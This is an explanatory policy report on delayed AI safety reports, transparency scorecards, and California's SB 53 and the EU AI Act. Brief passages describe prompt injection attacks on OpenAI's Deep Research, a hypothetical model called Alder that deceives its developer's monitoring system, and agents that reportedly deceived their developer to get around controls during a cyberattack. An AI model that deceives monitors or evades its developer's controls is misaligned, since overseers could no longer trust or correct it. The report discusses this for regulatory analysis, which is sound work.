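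The pledge to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and limitations also sets no deadline. Google had made similar promises to the White House and, in October 2023, under a voluntary G7 code of conduct. A report on 16 April literally fulfils a promise to report, but most people would take a promise to report on a product's safety to mean that the report will be available by the time they start using the product. If Google intended to publish a month after release, it could have said so when it signed.

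Some delay may be reasonable. If a company has to publish its report on release day, staff may rush the tests or spend time on documents when they should be looking for dangers. A fixed deadline, such as one month after release, would relieve that pressure and still give the public a date to hold the company to. But this argument does little to justify Google's delay. Google said it had finished its tests before 25 March, so it needed time only to write up the results, and it had not announced a deadline for doing so.

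Clause VII, on public transparency, lets companies withhold some sensitive information but makes no exception for "experimental" releases. It also sets no deadline, so critics could more easily fault Google's silence in late March and early April than prove that it violated the clause. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

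OpenAI released a product ahead of its system card some weeks before Google did. On 2 February 2025, it launched Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes a report on what it finds, first to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. The next day, OpenAI stated in an update to *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had rated the underlying model as "Medium" risk and would publish a system card when it extended access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan.

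OpenAI kept to that plan. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Plus subscribers were getting the tool the same day for $20 a month. OpenAI had used the interval for further human and automated testing of selected risks. This partly justifies the wait, since some of the card's evidence may not have existed on 2 February, but it also means that OpenAI was still doing some of its safety testing while customers used the tool.

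For 23 days, Pro subscribers had a risk rating for Deep Research but little of the evidence behind it. The missing evidence included test results that would have helped customers decide whether to give the tool confidential material. In a "prompt injection" attack, an AI tool reads a web page and follows malicious instructions in it. Such an attack on Deep Research could produce wrong answers or expose a user's private information. In OpenAI's tests of the launched version, no type of text-only attack succeeded more than 0.51% of the time. One type of attack in the multimodal tests, which go beyond text, worked in one of 38 attempts. OpenAI warned that some real attacks would be more advanced than those it tested.

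OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, but the company also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks below the level at which it would consider a model unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that the public could not know whether GPT-4.1 had exceeded that level. OpenAI had built GPT-4.1 for software developers, but eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that the company later added it to ChatGPT, which made it available to many more people.

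xAI launched Grok 4 on Wednesday 9 July 2025 in an hour-long demonstration. Elon Musk, the company's founder, claimed that it was "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". The day before, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Nobody mentioned this during the demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Willison (2025) was writing about Grok's behaviour that week when he remarked that the new model did not even have a model card. There was still none on 17 July, when Nolan (2025) published *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

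It is unclear exactly when xAI published the card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", which would make it 42 days late. But on 29 August, TIME wrote that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after the marked date, in which case it was at least 51 days late. xAI gave no public reason for the delay. It could not easily have given OpenAI's reason, because xAI claims in the card that the model achieves "new state-of-the-art performance" on challenging benchmarks.

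The Grok 4 card became the basis for later ones. It includes a test in which Grok receives requests that violate xAI's policy and a separate model judges whether it helped or refused. xAI repeated the test in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (17 November 2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (7 April 2026). This makes refusals easier to compare across versions, but Grok 4 users had no such results in the weeks after its launch.

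### The publication lags

The table counts from the first day that members of the public, including paying subscribers, could use a model. It also includes releases whose reports arrived promptly.

| Model | First public access | Safety report | Lag in days | Reason given for a late or missing report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Limited release to Pro subscribers |
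| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025; detailed results on 28 April | 22; 34 for the detailed results | "Experimental" release |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Early April 2025 | By 9 April 2025 | A few at most | |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Mid-April 2025 | None | Cannot be calculated | "Not a frontier model" |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | At most 1 | |
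| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, by the card's own date | 42, or at least 51 if TIME is right | None |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Same day | 0 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | February 2026 | At most 23 | |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 | |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August 2026 | By 13 August 2026 | At most 1 | |

These are selected cases, and the late ones are here because journalists and campaigners noticed them, so an average would be meaningless. (TIME gives 22 days for Deep Research, but the dates on OpenAI's own pages are 23 days apart.)

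OpenAI's record varies the most. Within three months it published one report on release day, published another more than three weeks late and decided not to write a third. The on-time report was the card for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI (2025) released as a "research preview" two days after publishing the late card for Deep Research. A company can therefore publish a report on release day even when it calls the model a preview, which weakens Google's excuse.

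Llama 4 compares well in the table only because the table measures the timing of safety reports. Kahn and Nolan found that Meta's model card was similar in length and detail to the one critics had attacked Google for, and AI safety experts criticised Meta's card too.

### How definitions decide who is late

Google and OpenAI both published their cards on time by their own definitions of "release". Google published its first card on the same day as the Preview version, and OpenAI published its card the day Plus subscribers got Deep Research. By the lawmakers' definition, under which deployment begins when the public can use a model, Google's card came 22 days after deployment and OpenAI's came 23 days after. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deployment", so each company could choose which event to count from.

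The lawmakers' definition is better for readers, because calling a model experimental does not change the risks to the people who use it. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google's approach to selling a car and asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which said it had already tested the model, but it is fairer as a criticism of the label, since calling a car experimental would not make it safer. A high price does little to limit access either. Anyone willing to pay $200 a month could use Deep Research, including people with bad intentions.

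Whether OpenAI's commitments covered GPT-4.1 depends on the definition of "frontier." The Seoul commitments cover only models that at least equal the most advanced ones, so OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 was exempt because the company had better models. That argument is weaker under the White House commitments if their frontier stays fixed at July 2023, because GPT-4.1 was more powerful than the GPT-4 of that time.

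OpenAI could also argue that a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already on sale with a safety report, which would be a sensible reason for a shorter report. But o3 beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks but not all, and the two models worked differently, so o3's safety results can't simply replace GPT-4.1's. A model's rank is also a poor guide to its danger. As the best models improve, the second-best model can pass a capability threshold that no model had reached a year earlier, and an exemption based on rank would still excuse its developer from disclosing this.

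Deciding what counts as a new model can be just as difficult. Google told Fortune that it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out fine-tuned versions, which are trained further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity and can behave quite differently from the original. A company that defined a family broadly enough could release a more dangerous version and point to an old report.

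Deep Research presents the same difficulty. The tool ran on an early version of o3, so customers were using a form of o3 on 2 February, 73 days before OpenAI released the model under its own name with its own report. Counting this as a 73-day lag for o3 would be unfair, because the Deep Research card covered the early version and OpenAI presumably changed the model before April. But without a rule for how much a model must change before it needs another report, neither a lag of 73 days nor a lag of zero is clearly wrong.

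Companies made all of these decisions themselves because their promises were voluntary. While campaigning in 2024, Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI. California's SB 53 later required companies to publish a transparency report by the day they deployed a model.

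### Reports on release day in 2026

At least two companies published model documentation promptly in 2026. Fortune reported on 9 June that Anthropic had released its first Mythos-class model to the public, and Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* the same day. xAI had taken at least six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4 but was much faster with Grok 4.6. 9to5Mac reported that model's release on 12 August, and xAI's card was online by the next day.

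It remains unverified whether Google and Meta published their safety reports on release day in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February and published its system card that month, but it is unclear whether both came out on the same day. Delays of a few weeks also matter more to readers than they used to, because companies now replace their models so quickly. OpenAI had built GPT-5.3-Codex's coding abilities into GPT-5.4 Thinking by 5 March, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If the card for GPT-5.3-Codex had been as late as the one for Deep Research, readers would have had it for five days before the next model arrived.

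## How outside groups have scored the companies' transparency, 2023 to 2026

Outside groups time how quickly companies report, and they also score how much companies disclose. The longest-running scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have published three times since October 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people build other products on.) The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year and gives each company a grade for information sharing. The two indexes measure different things, so a company can do fairly well on one and badly on the other.

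### How a company earns a point

The Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company therefore gets as much credit for publishing an organisation chart as for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results on time.

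For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to each submit a report on their flagship model that answered all 100 questions. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six more companies that it considered too significant to leave out, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for anything the researchers had missed. Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion.

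One indicator covers whether a company disclosed the type and amount of the main hardware it used to build its model. In 2024, Meta disclosed both, answering "16000 NVIDIA A100s". For Llama 4, in 2025, it reported 7.38 million hours of processing on Nvidia's H100 chips. That could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 20,000 running for two weeks, so Meta got no point because it had given the type but not the amount. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported "about 1,500 processors" and a rough split between Nvidia's and Google's chips, and lost no points for being approximate. Meta's 2025 answer is more useful than AI21's for estimating total computing power, but it did not include the number of chips, which the indicator requires.

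A company can also earn a point without revealing the information itself. If it rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the contract.

The team sent draft scores to every company, including those that had not written a report. Companies initially had a week to respond, and many then exchanged long emails with the researchers or met them. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, with AI21's rising by 19. Wan and colleagues want the index to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it, and by that standard the exchanges succeeded. But they also mean a score partly reflects how much work a company put into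 answering.

### The scores and the biggest gaps

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in any edition. Writer (72) and AI21 (66) were the only other companies to score above 50 that year, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The three top-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal risks, so it has a reason to ask where the training data came from. IBM may also have had less to protect than its larger rivals. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, which is small by frontier developers' standards. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about computing power when outside estimates suggested they had used the most.

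Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, scoring 15% of the available points on average. They scored 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. They scored 69% for the rules for users, which help protect the company in a dispute.

No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. If the training data included the test questions, the model may get a high score by reproducing memorized answers.

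Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on their models' abilities, but only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Google is not among the four. The team scored it on Gemini 2.5, whose first model card came out late. Five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. Only IBM published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about ability than risk because good ability results help sell a model, while risk results may help an injured customer sue.

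Some companies now give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic repeated the same sentence about protecting its "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 indicators. Google was more specific, arguing that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but the team had changed most of the indicators. It kept nine the same, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. It also made some of them stricter. Companies could previously earn a point for a description of their model's abilities as vague as "text generation", but they now have to list the abilities they specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

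The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index and averaged only 21.5, while the developer with the top score in 2024, 85, was no longer included. The nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of only five or six points. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16. Mistral (down 37 points), Meta (down from 60 to 31) and OpenAI (down from 49 to 35) accounted for most of the losses. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five and Google six. Since the questions had become harder, those small losses are poor evidence that the three companies had become more secretive.

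Six companies have been in every edition:

| Company | 2023 score | 2025 score | Change since 2023 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 | −29 |

The six companies' average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, but AI21 and Amazon account for all of the improvement. The other four companies' scores fell by about six points on average, and Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top of the group to the bottom.

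The method of collecting information also affects the comparison. In 2023 the team gathered all the information itself, and in 2024 it began asking companies for reports. Companies then made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of that year's rise. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports. The seven companies that wrote one averaged 54 points and the six that didn't averaged 25, partly because researchers can't find information that a company hasn't published. The companies that didn't write a report also seem less open in general. On six indicators that anyone could check, such as whether the company had released the model's weights, they averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for the others.

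Mistral's fall therefore has more than one cause. The company provided no report of its own, and its 2025 flagship, Medium 3, did not have open weights, unlike the model it described in 2024.

Meta wrote its own report in both years, so a missing report is not the explanation, and the researchers can point to information that Meta stopped publishing. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 described the kinds of requests the model should refuse. For Llama 4, Meta published no technical report and no similar description of refusals. It also stopped disclosing its training stages and the instructions it gave to the people who created training data.

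OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. The GPT-4 system card explained how OpenAI detected misuse and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user, but the o3 card included much less about this. The GPT-4 card is still public, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI still follows the practices it describes.

So the 17-point fall greatly exaggerates the change, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did become less open. Companies also became less willing to take part, a change that does not depend on how the researchers worded their questions. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. Of those that refused, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer and another said it was too busy.

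### The AI Safety Index's grades for information sharing

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, bases its scores on experts' judgment instead of a count of points. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six categories. They also sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven reviewers then gave letter grades, from A+ to F. Six were academics, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the seventh runs a youth group that campaigns on AI.

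The reviewers had a description of what each grade meant but decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Not all of them graded every category. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Readers can see the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments, but they can't work out exactly why a company got its grade.

Information sharing has ten indicators. Two concern documents about how a model should behave. One concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything. The other concerns the behaviour specification, a longer document that describes the values and limits the company wants the model to have. Two more indicators concern a voluntary G7 questionnaire, whose answers are public, and the EU Code of Practice.

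| Company | Grade | System prompts published | Behaviour specification published | G7 questionnaire | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | For its website and apps | Yes | Answered | Signed |
| OpenAI | B- | No | Yes | Answered | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | B- | No | No | Answered | Signed |
| Meta | D+ | No | Promised | Not answered | Declined |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No | No | Not answered | No public position |
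| xAI | D | Some | No | Not answered | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Z.ai | D | No | No | Not answered | No public position |
| DeepSeek | D- | No | No | Not answered | No public position |
| Mistral | D- | No | No | Not answered | Signed |

Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts and a document describing how its models should behave. Since August 2024 it has posted the system prompts for its Claude website and apps, including later changes. Willison found that the published text leaves out descriptions of the tools Claude can use. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its "constitution" for Claude, which relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, runs to about 28,000 words, and OpenAI trains people and models to apply it.

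The institute also looked at how companies report serious incidents. Anthropic has a written procedure for notifying the authorities and publishes reports on people who misuse Claude. OpenAI publishes similar reports but told the institute it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of its capability thresholds and poses a serious risk that it hasn't reduced.

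xAI's grade shows how little the two documents can count for. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts after unauthorised changes to them caused two scandals in 2025, whereas Google DeepMind published neither prompts nor a specification. Google DeepMind still finished well ahead, probably because it had answered the G7 questionnaire and the institute's survey, had promised to tell governments about some dangers and has leaders who often discuss extreme risks.

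Several indicators reward a company's opinions. These include whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, its record on AI safety laws, and whether its leaders warn the public about catastrophic risks. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. A company that published every document on the list but lobbied against regulation could therefore get a lower grade than its disclosures alone would earn.

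There is a case for counting some of this, because SB 53 is largely a disclosure law, and a company that opposes it is opposing a duty to tell outsiders more. The same argument doesn't apply to the statement on superintelligence, since a company can be completely open about its models and still think a ban is a mistake. The statement probably made little difference to the grades. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign it, and Z.ai still got a D. The institute also counts a reply to its own survey as an indicator, so companies get credit for cooperating with it.

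The Chinese companies' grades need to be interpreted with some care. Chinese rules require providers to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities, so these companies may tell their government things that they don't tell the public. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules but did not tell them how much allowance to make for them.

### Agents

Both indexes focus on each company's flagship model, but customers increasingly use agents, tools that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A third project, the AI Agent Index, covers 30 agents. Of the 13 with frontier levels of autonomy, only four had a system card written specifically for the agent.

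A card for the underlying model may not be enough, because an agent's tools create new dangers. For example, the prompt injection attacks that OpenAI tested on Deep Research depend on its ability to read web pages. A company could therefore do well in both other indexes while selling an agent whose particular risks it had never described.

### Why the rankings disagree

Anthropic comes first among the eight companies that appear in both indexes, and xAI and Mistral do badly in both. The two indexes differ most on DeepSeek, which finished three points behind OpenAI in the Transparency Index but got a D- for information sharing in the other, where OpenAI got a B-.

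| Company | Transparency Index 2025 (of 100) | Points for data properties and computing power (of 14) | Points for risks and safeguards (of 10) | Information-sharing grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | 7 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 3 | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 7 | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 5 | 2 | D- |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 1 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 0 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 | D- |
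| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0 | D |

The middle columns explain most of the difference. DeepSeek disclosed some information about how it built its model but very little about the model's risks. OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite, as OpenAI had with GPT-4. The Transparency Index gives points for both kinds of disclosure, but the AI Safety Index has no indicator for training data or computing power. If the Transparency Index counted only the ten points for risks and safeguards, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would take the top three places among these eight companies, as they do in the AI Safety Index.

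Which ranking is more useful depends on the reader. An author who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her books needs information about training data, which DeepSeek and OpenAI both mostly withhold. Someone worried about biological weapons would learn more from OpenAI's documents than from DeepSeek's. IBM's score of 95 on the Transparency Index would help that person little, because the index does not measure how dangerous a model is and the Future of Life Institute did not grade IBM.

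The two indexes also cover different periods. Wan and colleagues scored the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 and Llama 4. The institute looked at those models' successors about a year later, when Meta had new leadership and a fuller safety framework. The institute's evidence stops six days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so neither index covers the newest models.

### What a score leaves out

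A company can earn a point in the Transparency Index for publishing a bad result. On risk testing, IBM reported seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, where higher is better, for harms such as violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information. Scores of 0.30 would also have met the indicator, which requires only that IBM ran the tests and disclosed the results in time. None of the seven scores was specifically for biological weapons or hacking, the dangers most safety frameworks focus on.

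The AI Safety Index tries to judge safety as well as openness, and a company's grades for the two can differ widely. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade any company received in any category. It got a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company got a higher grade in that category.

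Neither group can check most of what companies write. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't describe them. It does not grade companies on how much they invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish that information. The Transparency Index has an indicator for security measures, and eight of the 13 companies earned the point in 2025 by describing their defences, which does not show whether those defences work.

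## Laws that require safety documents, 2025 to 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives the state some power to make AI companies publish safety documents. The European Union has required documents from the makers of general-purpose AI since August 2025 and gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Both laws let companies decide much of what the documents contain.

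### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do, and his veto led to an expert working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

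The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue therefore has to publish some basic facts about it, but doesn't need a safety framework.

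An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take about three months to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The 7.38 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 4 come to about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so even a well-known company's flagship model can fall outside the law. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the law by counting only the operations used to update a large model.

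OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, that it was "not a frontier model", would not work under this definition if the model had used enough computing power, even if the company had a better model. Outsiders usually can't check this, because companies disclose so little about computing power. The legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can tell if the law applies to it.

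### What companies have to publish

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The duty to comply is the biggest change from the voluntary commitments, because it is now illegal for a company to violate its own framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds and chooses safeguards, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to incidents and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

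SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it doesn't use them.

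The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Most of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted in a model card, such as error rates for different groups of people, falls outside this definition.

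A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

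Google took about five months to tell the public which outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe outside evaluators' involvement by the day they release a frontier model, although it does not require them to name the evaluators.

The law also defines deployment, which the Seoul commitments did not. A company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The only exception is for access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under this definition, Google would have struggled to defend its 22-day delay by calling the release "experimental", because access for hundreds of millions of free users is not primarily for evaluation. OpenAI could not have delayed its report on Deep Research until the release to $20 subscribers, assuming that the underlying model was above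 the computing threshold.

Companies have more freedom to decide what counts as a substantially modified version, though their frameworks must explain how they decide. A company can still choose a narrow definition that requires fewer reports, but it must do so before anyone asks why a particular model has no report.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This improves on the White House and Seoul commitments, which let a company omit information without saying so.

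However, SB 53 requires only summaries of the results in the transparency report, and it doesn't define how detailed they must be. A company that writes a vague summary hasn't redacted anything, so the maker of the invented model Alder could write only that the model "exceeded expert performance" on the virology test and leave out the score without explaining why.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

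A large developer that breaks any of these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. They may well worry more about a lawsuit's effect on their reputation than about the fine.

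### One release, document by document

Suppose Alder is above the computing threshold and its maker is a large frontier developer. As before, staff start using the model in-house on 2 February, forty customers get a preview on 10 March and everyone else gets access on 24 March. On 20 April, staff discover that Alder has been deceiving the company's monitoring system in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

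| Document | Reader | Deadline under SB 53 | Date for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Always in place, with a yearly review | Online before Alder exists |
| Transparency report, including the risk summaries | Public | By deployment | 10 March |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | 31 March, if the company reports by calendar quarter |
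| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 5 May |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury, if the incident threatens either | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery | 21 April |

The deadline is 10 March because the forty customers use Alder for their own work. If they had agreed mainly to test it, the deadline would be 24 March. If the company changes Alder substantially between the two dates, it needs a new report for the general release.

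The company does not have to tell the public about Alder during the five weeks when the model is used only internally. The Office of Emergency Services may not hear about it until the end of March, and then only if the company has assessed the catastrophic risks of using the model in-house. The company must send a summary of "any assessment", so the state gets the company's conclusions but not the tests behind them.

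Alder's deception counts as a critical safety incident because it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and made a catastrophe more likely. The other kinds all involve actual harm: death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk that materializes. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as a critical safety incident. An attack that hurts nobody can still qualify if the agents deceived their developer to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

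The office runs a confidential website for both kinds of report, which members of the public can also use to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Californians can't obtain the reports through a public records request, but the anonymised annual summaries will be public from 2027. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

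### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. It imposes stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and persuade regulators that its own methods are adequate.

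The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's documentation and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign. The safety chapter applies only to makers of models with systemic risk, while the transparency chapter also covers makers of less powerful models.

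The transparency chapter includes a standard Model Documentation Form, on which a company records the model's architecture, size, training data, computing power, energy use, intended uses and licence. The company fills in the form for each model and keeps it up to date, but doesn't have to publish it. The AI Office can ask for the information, and national regulators can ask for it through the Office. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter selection, mostly about what the model can do and how to connect it to other software. The figures for computing power and energy go only to regulators.

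These are some of the subjects on which companies scored worst in the Transparency Index. European regulators can obtain facts about a model that researchers have failed to get for three years, but the Act does not give researchers access to them. It does require companies to publish one document about training data, a summary of the content they used.

For Alder, assuming that the preview on 10 March counts as placing the model on the EU market, a signatory of all three chapters would have to produce these documents:

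| Document | Reader | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the computing threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of the company knowing that it does or will |
| Safety framework, unredacted except where national security law forbids it | AI Office | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
| Model Documentation Form | Regulators, on request | Complete by 10 March |
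| Information for businesses that build on Alder | Those businesses | 10 March for the basics, and normally within 14 days for further requests |
| Summary of training content | Public | 10 March |
| Model Report | AI Office | 10 March, or 31 March if the company sends an interim report first |
| Summary of the framework and Model Report | Public, if needed to assess or reduce the risks | No fixed date |
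| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm, such as harm to health, within fifteen. They may therefore have to report a cyberattack in Europe that would not count as a critical safety incident in California, because it caused no injuries or catastrophic damage and the model did not deceive its developer.

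Californians can read about Alder's risks on 10 March, but the EU's Code sets no deadline for making that information available to Europeans. The Code does give the AI Office the actual scores, sample questions and the company's full argument for releasing the model, while California's officials get no fuller version of the transparency report than the one on the company's website.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers yet, partly because it can ask a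 company for documents without announcing the request.

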